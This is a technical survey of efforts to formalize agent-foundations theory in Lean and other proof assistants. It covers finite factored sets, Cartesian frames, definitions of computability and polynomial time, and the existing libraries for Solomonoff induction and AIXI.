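1. *Orthogonality gives a polynomial identity.* Let C be the history of X given z. Each of the four polynomials Q(z), Q(x ∩ z), Q(y ∩ z) and Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) splits into a piece in the variables of C and a piece in the other variables. When one multiplies out Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) and Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) · Q(z), the same four pieces appear on both sides, so the products are equal. Putting in probabilities gives conditional independence.
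2. *Independence in every distribution gives the same identity.* Any positive numbers assigned to the variables become a distribution on the factored set after rescaling. The difference between the two products is therefore zero at all positive inputs, and only the zero polynomial has that property.
3. *The identity gives orthogonality.* Suppose some factor b were in the histories of both X and Y given z. Let p be the irreducible factor of Q(z) that contains b's variables. By the identity, p divides Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z). Polynomials factorize uniquely, so p must divide one of the two. It follows that p divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x, or Q(y ∩ z) for every y. In the former case, the factors whose variables are not in p are enough to generate X given z, so b was never in X's history. The latter case rules b out of Y's history in the same way.

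The earlier example shows why the theorem needs every distribution. Let x be the event that the first bit is 0 and y the event that the XOR is 0, with no conditioning. Then Q(x) = a₀(b₀ + b₁), Q(y) = a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, Q(x ∩ y) = a₀b₀ and Q(S) = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁). The difference between the two products is

Q(x ∩ y) · Q(S) − Q(x) · Q(y) = a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁).

This is zero when b₀ = b₁, so the two variables are independent whenever the second bit is fair. But it isn't the zero polynomial, so they are not orthogonal.

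Mathlib already has most of what the proof uses, including `Finset` for finite sets, `Fintype` for types with finitely many members, and more than one form of partition.

| Step | What Mathlib has | What a project must add |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the coordinates of two outcomes | `Finset.piecewise` | Nothing |
| Find the smallest set of factors | Intersections of finite sets | A proof that the intersection of two suitable sets is suitable |
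| Turn events into polynomials | `MvPolynomial`, for polynomials in any number of variables | The definition of Q(E) and the lemmas about how it splits |
| Pass from irreducible to prime | Unique factorization for these polynomials | Nothing |
| Show that a polynomial is zero | The theorem for polynomials that vanish at every real input | At most a short extension to positive inputs |

Of the new pieces, a lemma about the divisors of Q(E) would probably take the most work. No variable occurs in Q(E) to a power higher than 1. So if Q(E) = pq, then p and q have no variable in common, and no terms merge in their product. Garrabrant concludes in under a page that p is, up to a constant, the piece of Q(E) that belongs to some set of factors. In Lean, each remark about terms not merging would become a separate lemma about coefficients.

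The polynomial section takes up roughly six pages of the paper (18 to 24). About 15 pages of definitions and lemmas come before it, but the theorem doesn't need all of them.

### Factored space models and infinite sets

Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues rewrote the theory in the language of random variables. In a factored space model, the set of outcomes is a product of finite sets from the start, and a variable is any function on it. This version suits Lean better, because products and functions are basic there and nobody has to recover coordinates from partitions. The two conditions for a history become one line:

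```lean
variable {I V : Type*} {Ω : I → Type*} [DecidableEq I]

def Generates (J : Finset I) (X : (∀ i, Ω i) → V)
    (E : Set (∀ i, Ω i)) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ E, ∀ t ∈ E, J.piecewise s t ∈ E ∧ X (J.piecewise s t) = X s
```

Here `I` is the set of factors and `J.piecewise s t` is the outcome that takes its coordinates in J from s and the rest from t. The definition requires this mixed outcome to stay in E and to have the same value of X as s.

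Garrabrant and colleagues also give a different proof of the fundamental theorem, by Matthias Mayer. A short calculation with products of sets shows that orthogonality implies independence. For the converse, a factor counts as relevant to an event if changing only that factor's distribution can change the event's conditional probability. The proof shows that an event's history consists of exactly the relevant factors, and that if two events are independent in every distribution, no factor is relevant to both.

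The theorem also has a stronger form, in which independence throughout any small region of distributions is enough for orthogonality. Variables that are not orthogonal, such as the first bit and the XOR, can therefore be independent only on a set of distributions that contains no such region. The proof draws a line from a distribution in the region to any other distribution. Along the line, the failure of independence is a polynomial in one variable with infinitely many roots, so it is zero everywhere on the line. Mathlib has this fact about polynomials, so this step would be easy to formalize.

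A blueprint would have to order its theorems to avoid a circular proof. Pearl's graphs have their own test for independence, d-separation, and a classical theorem that the test finds exactly the independences the graph implies. Garrabrant and colleagues present this theorem as a special case of theirs, but their printed proof that d-separation matches orthogonality uses the classical theorem. Deriving the classical theorem from theirs would therefore require a direct proof of the match, which they mention but don't give.

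Factored space models are still finite. Garrabrant discusses going beyond finite sets in the 2021 paper, and the difficulty there shifts from proving theorems to choosing definitions. With finitely many factors that can each take infinitely many values, histories still exist, but Q(E) may be an infinite sum and the polynomial proof no longer works. Garrabrant conjectures that the theorem still holds. The equation for conditional independence would also need replacing, because a single value of a continuous Z usually has probability zero, which makes both sides zero.

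With infinitely many factors, the theorem probably fails. A likely counterexample is an infinite sequence of independent coin flips, each with its own bias, where X records whether every flip is tails and Y records whether every flip is heads. Both depend on every flip, so they should not be orthogonal. But for any choice of biases, at least one of the two events has probability zero, so X or Y is almost surely constant, and the two are independent.

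A variable may not even have a history, in the sense of a smallest set of factors that determines it. Let Z be whether the number of heads is finite. Changing finitely many flips doesn't affect Z, so after removing any finite set of factors, the rest still determine Z. No factor is in all of these remaining sets, and the empty set doesn't determine Z. Garrabrant considers three definitions of orthogonality here and prefers one because of a conjecture. In Lean, a small detail in the definition of history would settle how to handle such cases without anyone noticing. If the history is the intersection of all sets J that generate Z, it is empty. If J ranges only over finite sets, as in the code above, no J qualifies, and the history is the set of all factors, which is by convention the intersection of no sets.

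### Cartesian frames and Chu spaces

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives a world a · e for each pair. It is a table with worlds as entries:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, hands full | dry, hands full |
| Leave umbrella | wet, hands free | dry, hands free |

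*Cartesian Frames* (2021) treats this as a generalized decision matrix and adds morphisms between frames. Let C have agent options A and environment options E, and let D have agent options B and environment options F, where b ⋆ f is the world that results from b and f. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for all a and f. So D's agent can imitate any option of C's agent, with h translating D's environment options into C's.

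Mathematicians already knew Cartesian frames as Chu spaces. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains that he renamed them because interpreting the table as an agent and its environment raises different mathematical questions.

Sometimes the only difference between two frames is that one has duplicate rows or columns. If the umbrella table had separate rows for carrying the umbrella in the left hand and in the right, with the same worlds in both, the extra row would not change what the agent can bring about. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if merging identical rows and identical columns turns them into the same table, up to relabelling the options. In Lean this requires a quotient of A, a quotient of E, and a proof that the table is well defined on them. One round of merging is enough, because two columns that differ in some row still differ there after identical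 rows have merged.

The theory also describes agents inside larger agents. A frame C is a subagent of a frame D if, for every option e of C's environment, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and an option f of D's environment with h(f) = e. For example, suppose a player chooses a, a teammate chooses t and an opponent chooses o, and these choices together determine the world. In the player's frame, the agent's options are the player's choices a, and the environment's options are the pairs (t, o). In the team's frame, the agent's options are the pairs (a, t), and the environment's options are the opponent's choices o. For a given (t, o), the maps g(a) = (a, t) and h(o′) = (t, o′) form a morphism from the player's frame to the team's. Since h(o) = (t, o), the player is a subagent of the team.

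A second definition of subagent uses only morphisms. Let ⊥ be the frame whose agent picks the world directly and whose environment has one option. Then C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ is the composite of a morphism from C to D and one from D to ⊥. The proof that the two definitions agree takes a few lines. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to a choice of one option e of C's environment, since e determines which world each a maps to. A composite through D amounts to choosing an option f of D's environment and applying h to get h(f). Both definitions therefore require every e to equal some h(f). Composing morphisms also shows that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent.

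None of this needs category theory beyond composing functions. The full theory does, because it combines frames into new ones whose options can be morphisms. In *cartesian frames definitions*, the agent's options in the frame C ⊸ D are the morphisms from C to D, and each of the environment's options pairs an option of C's agent with an option of D's environment. Mathlib has categories, products and sums of objects, and a general framework for tensor products. A project would have to build the category of Chu spaces, define the operations and prove that they fit the framework. Most of these proofs would be routine but tedious, since operations such as the tensor product are associative only up to relabelling.

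One library could serve both theories. As Garrabrant points out, a Cartesian frame is in effect a factored set with two factors and a map to W, except that the factored set doesn't record which factor is the agent. The team example has three factors, one for each person's choice. Garrabrant also thinks that factored sets capture time, which Cartesian frames mostly don't, so a project that began with factored spaces could add frames later with little extra work.

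## How can a proof assistant state that a reasoner is computable or efficient?

Finite factored sets need only finite sets and functions, but many of the remaining theorems in agent foundations are about reasoners that a computer could run. This is awkward to state in Lean. A function there only has to assign one output to each input, and nobody has to know how to calculate it. Lean accepts this definition, for example:

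```lean
open Classical in
noncomputable def halts (c : Nat.Partrec.Code) : Bool :=
  decide (c.eval 0).Dom
```

The function `halts` takes a program `c` and returns true if `c` halts on input 0 and false otherwise. Turing proved that no program can do this for every `c`. Lean still accepts the definition because `Classical.choice`, one of its three standard axioms, lets a function be defined without a method for computing it. If someone formalizes "there is a computable agent with this property" as the existence of a function from observations to actions, the proof could use an agent that calls `halts`.

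Lean requires the label `noncomputable` on a definition it can't compile, but the label isn't a property of the function, so no theorem can mention it. It would also be a poor test of computability. For example, the function that is 1 everywhere if there are infinitely many twin primes and 0 everywhere otherwise is constant, and therefore computable, but its obvious definition needs the label.

A formalization therefore has to define "computable". One example is a program that, on input n, prints a rational number q(n) in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as 5n³ + 2. The efficiently computable traders of logical induction are programs of roughly this kind. There are four main ways to state that such a program exists, and some capture only part of the claim.

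### Defining programs inside the proof assistant

The most direct way is to define a model of computation. *Formalizing Computability Theory via Partial Recursive Functions* (Carneiro, 2019) does this for Mathlib. Partial recursive functions are built from a few simple operations on natural numbers, such as packing two numbers into one. These are combined by composition, recursion, and searching for the least number that passes a test. The search may never end, so a partial recursive function can lack a value at some inputs. Carneiro preferred them to Turing machines, which need a lot of tedious encoding before they can do anything interesting.

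Mathlib covers other types by assigning a number to each value. A function is computable if the corresponding function on numbers is partial recursive, so the first half of the example is written `Computable q`. Mathlib's *Gödel Numbering for Partial Recursive Functions* also treats programs as data. Every partial recursive function has a code, and a universal function, `eval`, runs any code on any input. A theorem can therefore be about all programs, as in "no program can predict this sequence".

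This approach proves that a program exists, but each operation needs its own proof of computability. For example, to show that an agent can add two prices and compare the sum with a third, a project must first prove that adding and comparing rationals is computable under Mathlib's encoding of them as natural numbers.

Michael Norrish's development in HOL4 uses the lambda calculus instead, in which programs compute by substituting arguments into function bodies. Carneiro considers this cleaner than Turing machines, though partial functions still cause complications. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) later reported that Catt and Norrish had used HOL4 to formalize many properties of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

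Partial recursive functions have no built-in notion of a step. In Isabelle, *Theory Universal* adds one by simulating them on an abstract machine. Mathlib has a bounded version of `eval`, called `evaln`, but its bound limits how large the numbers may become, which is not the same as time. For the second half of the example, Mathlib's *Computable functions* defines a machine with finitely many stacks and counts its steps. The whole example then becomes:

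```lean
def PolyTime (code : ℚ → List Bool) (q : ℕ → ℚ) : Prop :=
  Nonempty (Turing.TM2ComputableInPolyTime
    (fun n : ℕ => List.replicate n true) code q)
```

`Nonempty` turns a specific machine with a polynomial time bound into the statement that such a machine exists. The other two parts are encodings, which represent the input and output as lists of symbols.

### Why polynomial time is harder than computability

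Polynomial time normally means polynomial in the length of the input. A million has only 20 binary digits, so a program that reads n in binary and runs in polynomial time may have time for far fewer than n steps. The definition above therefore represents n as a list of n marks.

The output encoding is more dangerous. Mathlib accepts any function as `code`, including one that turns every rational into the empty list. With that encoding, a machine that erases its input and halts computes every q in polynomial time, even an uncomputable one. Requiring different values to have different codes is not enough. In Carneiro's example, halting Turing machines get even numbers and the others get odd numbers, which makes the halting problem trivial.

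Some encodings that work for defining computability are unsuitable for defining efficiency. Mathlib numbers lists by repeated pairing, and each new element roughly squares the code. The code for a list of ten zeros has 91 digits, and the code for twenty zeros has about 93,000. This doesn't affect whether a function is computable, but a program that runs in time polynomial in the length of the code can take exponentially many steps in the length of the list.

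Composition needs a proof too. Suppose one machine takes at most p(n) steps on inputs of length n, and a second takes at most r(m) steps on inputs of length m. The first machine adds at most one symbol per step, so its output has length at most max(1, n) + p(n). Running both takes at most

p(n) + r(max(1, n) + p(n))

steps, which is again at most a polynomial. CSLib's *Single-Tape Turing Machines*, from the Lean community's computer science library, proves this on the condition that r never decreases. Without that condition, the time bound for the longest possible output might not cover a shorter one.

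Composing a fixed number of polynomial-time stages gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but a loop whose length depends on n may not run in polynomial time even if each step does. For example, if a loop starts with 1/2 and squares it n times, each squaring takes polynomial time in the length of the current number, but the final denominator is 2^(2ⁿ), which has more than a billion binary digits when n = 30. A formalization must therefore bound the size of every intermediate value, whereas a paper might only remark that the algorithm is clearly polynomial.

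Formal step counts are also useful because anyone can compare them with published runs. The Lean model in *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (2026) reproduced all but one of the step counts in published test runs. The exception was listed as 1,073, but recalculation gave 1,173. A second machine that should take the same number of steps also took 1,173, so the published figure is probably a misprint.

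### Working in a logic where functions are computable

Another approach is synthetic computability. In Rocq without extra axioms, defining a function requires a method of calculating it, so declaring q to be a function from natural numbers to rationals already guarantees that q is computable, without a machine model or program encoding. Yannick Forster and colleagues have developed much of computability theory this way. For example, a set is decidable if some function returns true exactly on its members. *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (2023) extends the approach to computations that can use an oracle.

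The guarantee comes from outside the logic, since Rocq alone doesn't prove that every function has a program. An axiom called Church's thesis adds this claim. *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020) studies how it relates to other axioms, and *Parametric Church's Thesis* (2021) develops a form of the theory that doesn't assume the axiom of choice. Adding Church's thesis to Mathlib would make Lean's logic contradictory, because `halts` would then need a program, which is impossible. A project that assumed Church's thesis would therefore give up Mathlib's probability theory, which uses classical axioms freely.

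A synthetic approach would also lose the polynomial bound. Two Rocq functions with the same outputs may differ greatly in speed, but the logic has no operation that takes a function and returns its running time. Forster and Fabian Kunze built a tool that translates Rocq functions into a lambda calculus with time bounds, which brings back an explicit model of computation. Gäher and Kunze later proved a major theorem of complexity theory in that calculus, but they still found the resource analysis "a major overhead", according to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026). Synthetic computability therefore suits theorems about what any program could do much better than theorems about efficient reasoners.

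### Replacing "computable" with an abstract class

Many proofs use very little about computable functions. They may need only that there are countably many of them, and that adding two of them gives another. A formalization can assume just those properties:

```lean
structure FunctionClass where
  carrier : Set (ℕ → ℚ)
  countable : carrier.Countable
  const : ∀ r : ℚ, (fun _ : ℕ => r) ∈ carrier
  add : ∀ p ∈ carrier, ∀ q ∈ carrier, p + q ∈ carrier
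```

The example becomes `q ∈ C.carrier`, for a class `C`. A theorem about every such class applies to the polynomial-time functions once someone proves that they satisfy the conditions.

Bayesian mixtures show how far this can go. Let ν₁, ν₂, … be a countable list of probability distributions over possible data, and let ξ = Σ 2⁻ⁱ νᵢ. Then ξ(x) ≥ 2⁻ⁱ νᵢ(x) for all data x, so

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + i.

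The left side is the total surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with the mixture ξ. Whichever νᵢ is true, that total is at most i bits more than if they had known νᵢ from the start. The argument requires countability but no computation, so a formalization does not need to define Turing machines first.

A theorem must formalize computation if it claims that the reasoner itself is computable. Suppose f₁, f₂, … lists all the functions in a class. The function d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 differs from each fᵢ at input i, so it is outside the class. A reasoner that simulates every member could calculate d, so it generally needs more computational power than the members have. A theorem about a computable reasoner that outperforms every efficient opponent therefore needs a class for the opponents, a larger class for the reasoner, and a program that enumerates the opponents.

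An abstract class can also be too small to be useful. A class containing only the constant functions satisfies all the conditions above. A worse mistake would be to assume contradictory conditions, much as in Li's expected-utility theorem. Senellart and Gnatenko found projects advertising machine-checked complexity results whose main theorems reduced to `True` or used complexity classes that were only unexplained axioms. Constructing one real example of the class guards against this. Another good test is to prove that some things meet a definition and others don't, as *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* does for its definition of a universal machine.

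This option takes the least work at the start of the four, but it still requires a machine model later. Better links between models would reduce that later work. Carneiro (2021) argued on the Lean community's chat that users should be free to choose any suitable model, but Mathlib then had no framework for transferring results about classes such as P between equivalent models. *feat(Computability): Abstract machine model* (crei, 2026), a draft proposal for CSLib, would have each model supply a function that returns its output, time and memory use. Users could then prove that two models agree up to a polynomial.

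### Writing a program and proving it correct

A proof that some program exists may not need a general definition of a program, because the author can write the program itself. The author defines it as an ordinary Lean function, checks that Lean can compile it, and proves separately that its outputs have the required properties. Readers can observe that the function is computable by running it, but its computability is not part of the theorem. This method also cannot handle claims about every program, such as "no efficient trader can exploit these prices".

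Running time is again hard to state because it is unclear how to count the steps of a native Lean function, as *Complexity Theory in CSLib* (Bailey, 2025) notes. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a type, `TimeM`, that pairs a value with a number of ticks. The programmer marks the operations that count as a tick, and Lean adds up the ticks. In the paper's example, merge sort takes at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons on a list of n elements.

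The theorem is only as good as the ticks. This version of the squaring program charges one tick per multiplication:

```lean
def q : ℕ → TimeM ℚ
  | 0 => return 1 / 2
  | n + 1 => do
    let x ← q n
    TimeM.tick
    return x * x
```

If a program starts with x = 1/2 and replaces x with `x * x` n times, with one tick per step, Lean could prove that it takes exactly n ticks, although printing the answer takes exponentially many steps. Replacing `x * x` with `x / 2` gives 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which a machine can print in polynomial time, but the tick count is the same. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users can place ticks wrongly, and that the method cannot directly show that every algorithm for a problem is slow. They plan to add explicit machine models.

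A programming language can enforce the bound instead. In LFPL, a language that restricts how programs may reuse data, every well-typed program runs in polynomial time. *LFPL* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of a polynomial bound under the language's own cost measure. The paper relies on standard methods to carry the bound over to Turing machines and does not formalize that step. In the example, q would have to be written in LFPL, where some efficient programs may be hard to express.

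### Lower semicomputable functions and lists of programs

Universal priors, which give weight to every computable hypothesis at once, need something weaker than computability. Their values are real numbers that a program can approach from below without ever knowing how close it is. A function f is lower semicomputable if some program produces rational lower bounds g(x, 0) ≤ g(x, 1) ≤ … that converge to f(x):

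```lean
def LowerSemicomputable (f : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∃ g : ℕ × ℕ → ℚ, Computable g ∧
    (∀ x, Monotone fun k => g (x, k)) ∧
    ∀ x, IsLUB (Set.range fun k => (g (x, k) : ℝ)) (f x)
```

`IsLUB` means that f(x) is the least upper bound of the values g(x, k) over all k. `Computable` applies to g because Mathlib can encode rationals as natural numbers, but it cannot apply to f because the real numbers are uncountable. For example, the function f that is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest is not computable, but it is lower semicomputable, since g(x, k) can be 1 if program x halts within k steps and 0 otherwise. A bound that is still 0 does not show whether it will later rise.

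An equivalent definition requires a program that lists every pair (x, r) with r rational and r < f(x). Mathlib's predicate `REPred` expresses this directly, so a project could use whichever definition makes its proofs shorter.

A universal prior also needs a program that lists its hypotheses. No program can list exactly the computable functions that have a value at every input, because the function d constructed above would be computable but missing from the list. Lower semicomputable functions avoid this obstacle. Suppose each hypothesis gives the natural numbers non-negative weights that total at most 1. A program can run all the codes in rotation for longer and longer, treat each code's output as lower bounds on such weights, and accept a new bound only if that code's total stays at most 1. If a code stops producing bounds, its weights stay at the last accepted values. This procedure leaves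 valid hypotheses unchanged and turns every other code into a valid one, so it lists all the lower semicomputable hypotheses of this kind and nothing else.

Mathlib's codes and `evaln` are enough for this construction, since every halting computation finishes once the bound is large enough. KolmogorovMathlib's *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4* builds on the same part of Mathlib.

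### The libraries in late 2026

Mathlib covers computability well but has little on efficiency. In June 2026, its page on polynomial time still proved only that the identity function runs in polynomial time. Verified zkEVM's *Polynomial Time Computations*, part of a cryptography library that tried to use Mathlib's definition, warned that the definition needed more background theory to be usable in practice. CSLib adds the composition theorem for polynomial-time functions, but Senellart and Gnatenko found in September that neither Mathlib nor CSLib defined any complexity classes.

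Samuel Schlesinger's Complexitylib does much more. By October it had P, NP and many other classes, defined with multi-tape Turing machines, and proofs that its definition of polynomial time agrees with CSLib's and with that of a more realistic machine with random-access memory. It also has Cobham's theorem, which defines FP, the class of functions computable in polynomial time, without machines. These are the functions that can be built from a few simple ones by composition and a form of recursion that limits the length of the output. This definition would suit a project that began with an abstract class, since it includes closure under composition.

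The Cook–Levin theorem gives some idea of what machine models cost. It shows that every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, reduces to the satisfiability of a logical formula. Senellart and Gnatenko counted the lines each development needs, leaving out general libraries:

| Development | Proof assistant | Basis | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gäher and Kunze | Rocq | Lambda calculus | 19,658 |
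| Balbach | Isabelle | Turing machines | 43,946 |
| Complexitylib | Lean | Turing machines | 29,693 |
| Senellart and Gnatenko | Lean | Logic over finite structures | 6,262 |

The last, whose figure includes the link back to machines, is much shorter because it defines complexity classes by the kind of sentence that can describe a problem. For instance, a graph is bipartite if there exists a set of vertices such that every edge has exactly one end in it. Any property with a description of this form ("there exist relations such that…") is in NP. The library doesn't count steps, so it cannot express a time bound such as 5n³ + 2. Because it deals with yes-or-no problems, a project would also have to turn q into questions about the digits of q(n).

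For the running example, Complexitylib's FP looks like the best starting point, with n written in unary. A project would still have to choose an encoding of the rationals and probably prove that arithmetic on them takes polynomial time. If a theorem requires only that its reasoner be computable, Mathlib's definitions are enough.

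## Can Solomonoff induction and AIXI be formalized as groundwork?

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that uses the same weighting to choose its actions. No computer can run either exactly, so a formalization needs a theory of computability but no bounds on running time. Much of the theory behind Solomonoff induction now exists in Lean. AIXI appears to have no formalization in any proof assistant as of November 2026, although it was the eventual goal of the HOL4 work on Kolmogorov complexity.

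### Program length as probability

The prefix Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, on a universal machine where no halting program is the beginning of another. The weights 2^(−|p|) of all halting programs p behave like probabilities because they add up to at most 1. This bound, called Kraft's inequality, holds because the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with p form an interval of length 2^(−|p|), and the intervals for different halting programs don't overlap. Catt illustrates it with the strings 1, 01, 001, 0001 and 00001, whose weights add up to 31/32.

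A hypothesis about a sequence of bits is a semimeasure:

```lean
structure Semimeasure where
  weight : List Bool → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ x, 0 ≤ weight x
  root : weight [] ≤ 1
  split : ∀ x, weight (x ++ [false]) + weight (x ++ [true]) ≤ weight x
```

Here `weight x` is the probability that the data begin with x. The last line is an inequality because a program may print x and then run forever without printing anything else. Solomonoff's hypotheses are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which a program can list.

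Let K(ν) be the complexity of the hypothesis ν's number in such a list. The universal mixture is a Bayesian mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)), so ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all hypotheses. Like any such mixture, it satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

for every ν and x. This property is called dominance.

Solomonoff's own version, M(x), is the probability that a universal monotone machine (one that never erases its output) prints something beginning with x when given random bits as input. M has the same property up to a constant factor, because the random input may begin with a description of ν and instructions for sampling from it.

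The usual formula for M needs care in Lean. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives M(x) as the sum of 2^(−|p|) over programs p whose output begins with x. Read literally, this sum is infinite if it has any terms, because it also includes every extension of each program it counts. The formal definition must either count only programs with no shorter prefix whose output also begins with x, or define M(x) as the measure of a set of infinite inputs. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) sets up the uniform measure that the second option requires.

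It would also be a mistake to replace M(x) with 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that the two aren't equal, even up to a constant factor.

### The convergence theorem and its constant

Suppose the data come from a computable probability measure μ. At step t, let pₜ be the probability that μ gives to the next bit being 1, and let qₜ be the probability that ξ gives to it. Both depend on the bits seen so far. Solomonoff's theorem is that

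Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where the sum runs over all steps and E is the average under μ. The proof has four steps.

1. By dominance, ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is at most K(μ) ln 2 for every string x that μ allows. The average of this logarithm over strings of length n is therefore also at most K(μ) ln 2.
2. The probability of a string is a product of conditional probabilities, so the average splits into n terms, one for each step. Each term is the expected KL divergence between μ's and ξ's predictions for the next bit.
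3. Pinsker's inequality says that the KL divergence between two predictions of a bit is at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)². It assumes that each prediction's two probabilities add up to 1, and ξ's may add up to less. Raising ξ's probability of a 0 to 1 − qₜ can only lower the divergence, so the bound still holds.
4. Twice the sum of the expected squared errors over n steps is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2. Since n was arbitrary, the same bound holds for the infinite sum.

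For K(μ) = 100 bits, the total expected squared error is at most 34.7. Each step where the prediction is off by 0.1 or more contributes at least 0.01, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 3,466, however long the sequence is. Summing the squared errors for both possible bits changes the constant to ln 2 and the bound to 69.3. Using M instead of ξ adds a constant to K(μ) that depends on the machine.

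Like the earlier bound on a mixture's total surprise, the theorem holds for any countable class of hypotheses with positive weights. For each n, the averages are finite sums over strings, but a stronger conclusion, that the predictions converge with probability 1, requires a measure on infinite sequences. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_extension4* contains the theorem that constructs such a measure from probabilities on finite strings.

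### What HOL4 and Lean already have

Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish formalized Kolmogorov complexity in HOL4 while Catt was a doctoral student at the Australian National University. They proved the following, with the first two results covering plain complexity but not prefix complexity:

- Changing the universal machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant.
- No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.
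- Kraft's inequality holds, and so does its converse for any finite list of code lengths.
- The weights of the halting programs of a universal prefix machine add up to at most 1.

They also proved a series of inequalities, including one showing that extra information raises a string's complexity by at most a constant. The whole development takes about 5,800 lines, including 2,031 for Kraft's inequality and 1,250 for background facts about strings and numbers. Catt lists Solomonoff's distribution and the arithmetical hierarchy among the parts still to do. HOL4 therefore has much of the complexity theory behind the weights on hypotheses, but not the semimeasures that those weights multiply.

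Alexey Milovanov's Lean library has gone further. When Milovanov (2026) announced it in February, in *Foundations of Kolmogorov complexity*, it contained much the same basic results for plain complexity. By June it also had prefix complexity, lower semicomputable semimeasures, and lemmas about mixtures and dominance, according to Reservoir's *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*. The documentation at that time described this part as still under active development and not a finished textbook theory.

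Reservoir's page for *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) dates the latest release to 15 November and lists monotone complexity, Solomonoff induction and Solomonoff prediction of selected bits among the contents. The page names Solomonoff induction but doesn't give the theorem. Anyone who wants to build on the theorem should check in the Lean files whether it allows more than two symbols, whether it concerns M or a mixture, and what constant it has.

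The list gives more detail about a related method that predicts with one hypothesis at a time. After seeing data x, this method picks the computable measure Q with the lowest score 3K(Q) − log₂ Q(x). The first term penalizes complexity and the second penalizes a bad fit, so a 50-bit hypothesis replaces a 10-bit one only if it fits the data better by more than 120 bits. KolmogorovMathlib has proofs of two results closely related to Solomonoff's theorem. For every computable source, the expected sum of this method's squared errors is finite, and its predictions merge with the true ones on every sequence that is random for that source.

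### What AIXI adds

AIXI interacts with an environment. At each step t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. With a lifetime of m steps, it chooses

```text
a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m}
        (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e_1…e_m ‖ a_1…a_m)
```

This is an expectimax formula, because it alternates between averaging over possible percepts and choosing the best response to each. The mixture ξ is now over environments, and ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the probability of the percepts if the agent takes those actions. *Intuitive explanation of AIXI* uses a simpler form, in which the hypotheses are deterministic programs weighted by 2^(−length), and the agent learns by deleting the programs that a new percept contradicts.

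An environment is a chronological semimeasure, which means that the probability of a percept can't depend on later actions. A formalization could build this into the type:

```lean
structure Environment (A E : Type*) [Fintype E] where
  weight : List (A × E) → ℝ
  nonneg : ∀ h, 0 ≤ weight h
  root : weight [] ≤ 1
  split : ∀ h a, ∑ e, weight (h ++ [(a, e)]) ≤ weight h
```

The weight of a history depends only on the actions in it, so future actions have no way to affect it.

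For an agent with no fixed lifetime, the formula must also multiply each reward rₜ by a discount factor γₜ, where the factors have a finite sum. A policy's value then has two definitions, which agree for probability measures but not for semimeasures. The iterative definition computes the expected reward over histories of length m and lets m grow, so a history that ends early contributes nothing. The recursive definition adds each reward when it arrives, so rewards received before a history ends still count.

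Suppose γₜ = 2^(−t), and the agent can either take a reward of 1 now, after which the percepts stop forever, or receive 0.1 at every step. Receiving 0.1 at every step is worth 0.1 under both definitions. Taking the 1 now is worth 0 under the iterative definition and 0.5 under the recursive one, so the agent should choose the steady rewards under the iterative definition and the immediate reward under the recursive one. Catt notes that researchers sometimes interpret the end of the percepts as the agent's death. Under that interpretation, the choice of definition determines how AIXI values the rewards it received before dying.

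Proving that an optimal policy exists is a smaller problem. With finitely many actions and percepts and a fixed lifetime, every maximum in the formula is over a finite set. With discounting, rewards far in the future have little total weight, so the infinite-horizon value is a limit of finite-horizon values. Choosing a best action after every history then gives an optimal policy.

Two actions may tie for best, so there may be several optimal policies. A theorem about AIXI must either cover all of them or specify a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the tied action that comes first on a list.

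### A positive target: learning to act well where possible

Hutter's self-optimization theorem is a good first target because it needs no theory of computation. Let a policy's shortfall in an environment be the difference between the best possible average reward over m steps and the average reward the policy earns. Suppose that, for a countable class of environments, there are policies π₁, π₂, …, one for each lifetime m, whose shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class. Then the same is true of the policies ρ₁, ρ₂, … that are optimal for a mixture Σ w_ν ν with all weights positive.

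1. The value of any fixed policy in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments.
2. Since ρₘ is optimal for the mixture, its weighted total shortfall is at most that of πₘ.
3. Each shortfall of πₘ tends to zero and never exceeds 1, and the weights have a finite sum, so the weighted total tends to zero.
4. No shortfall is negative, so each w_ν times the shortfall of ρₘ in ν also tends to zero. Dividing by w_ν gives the theorem.

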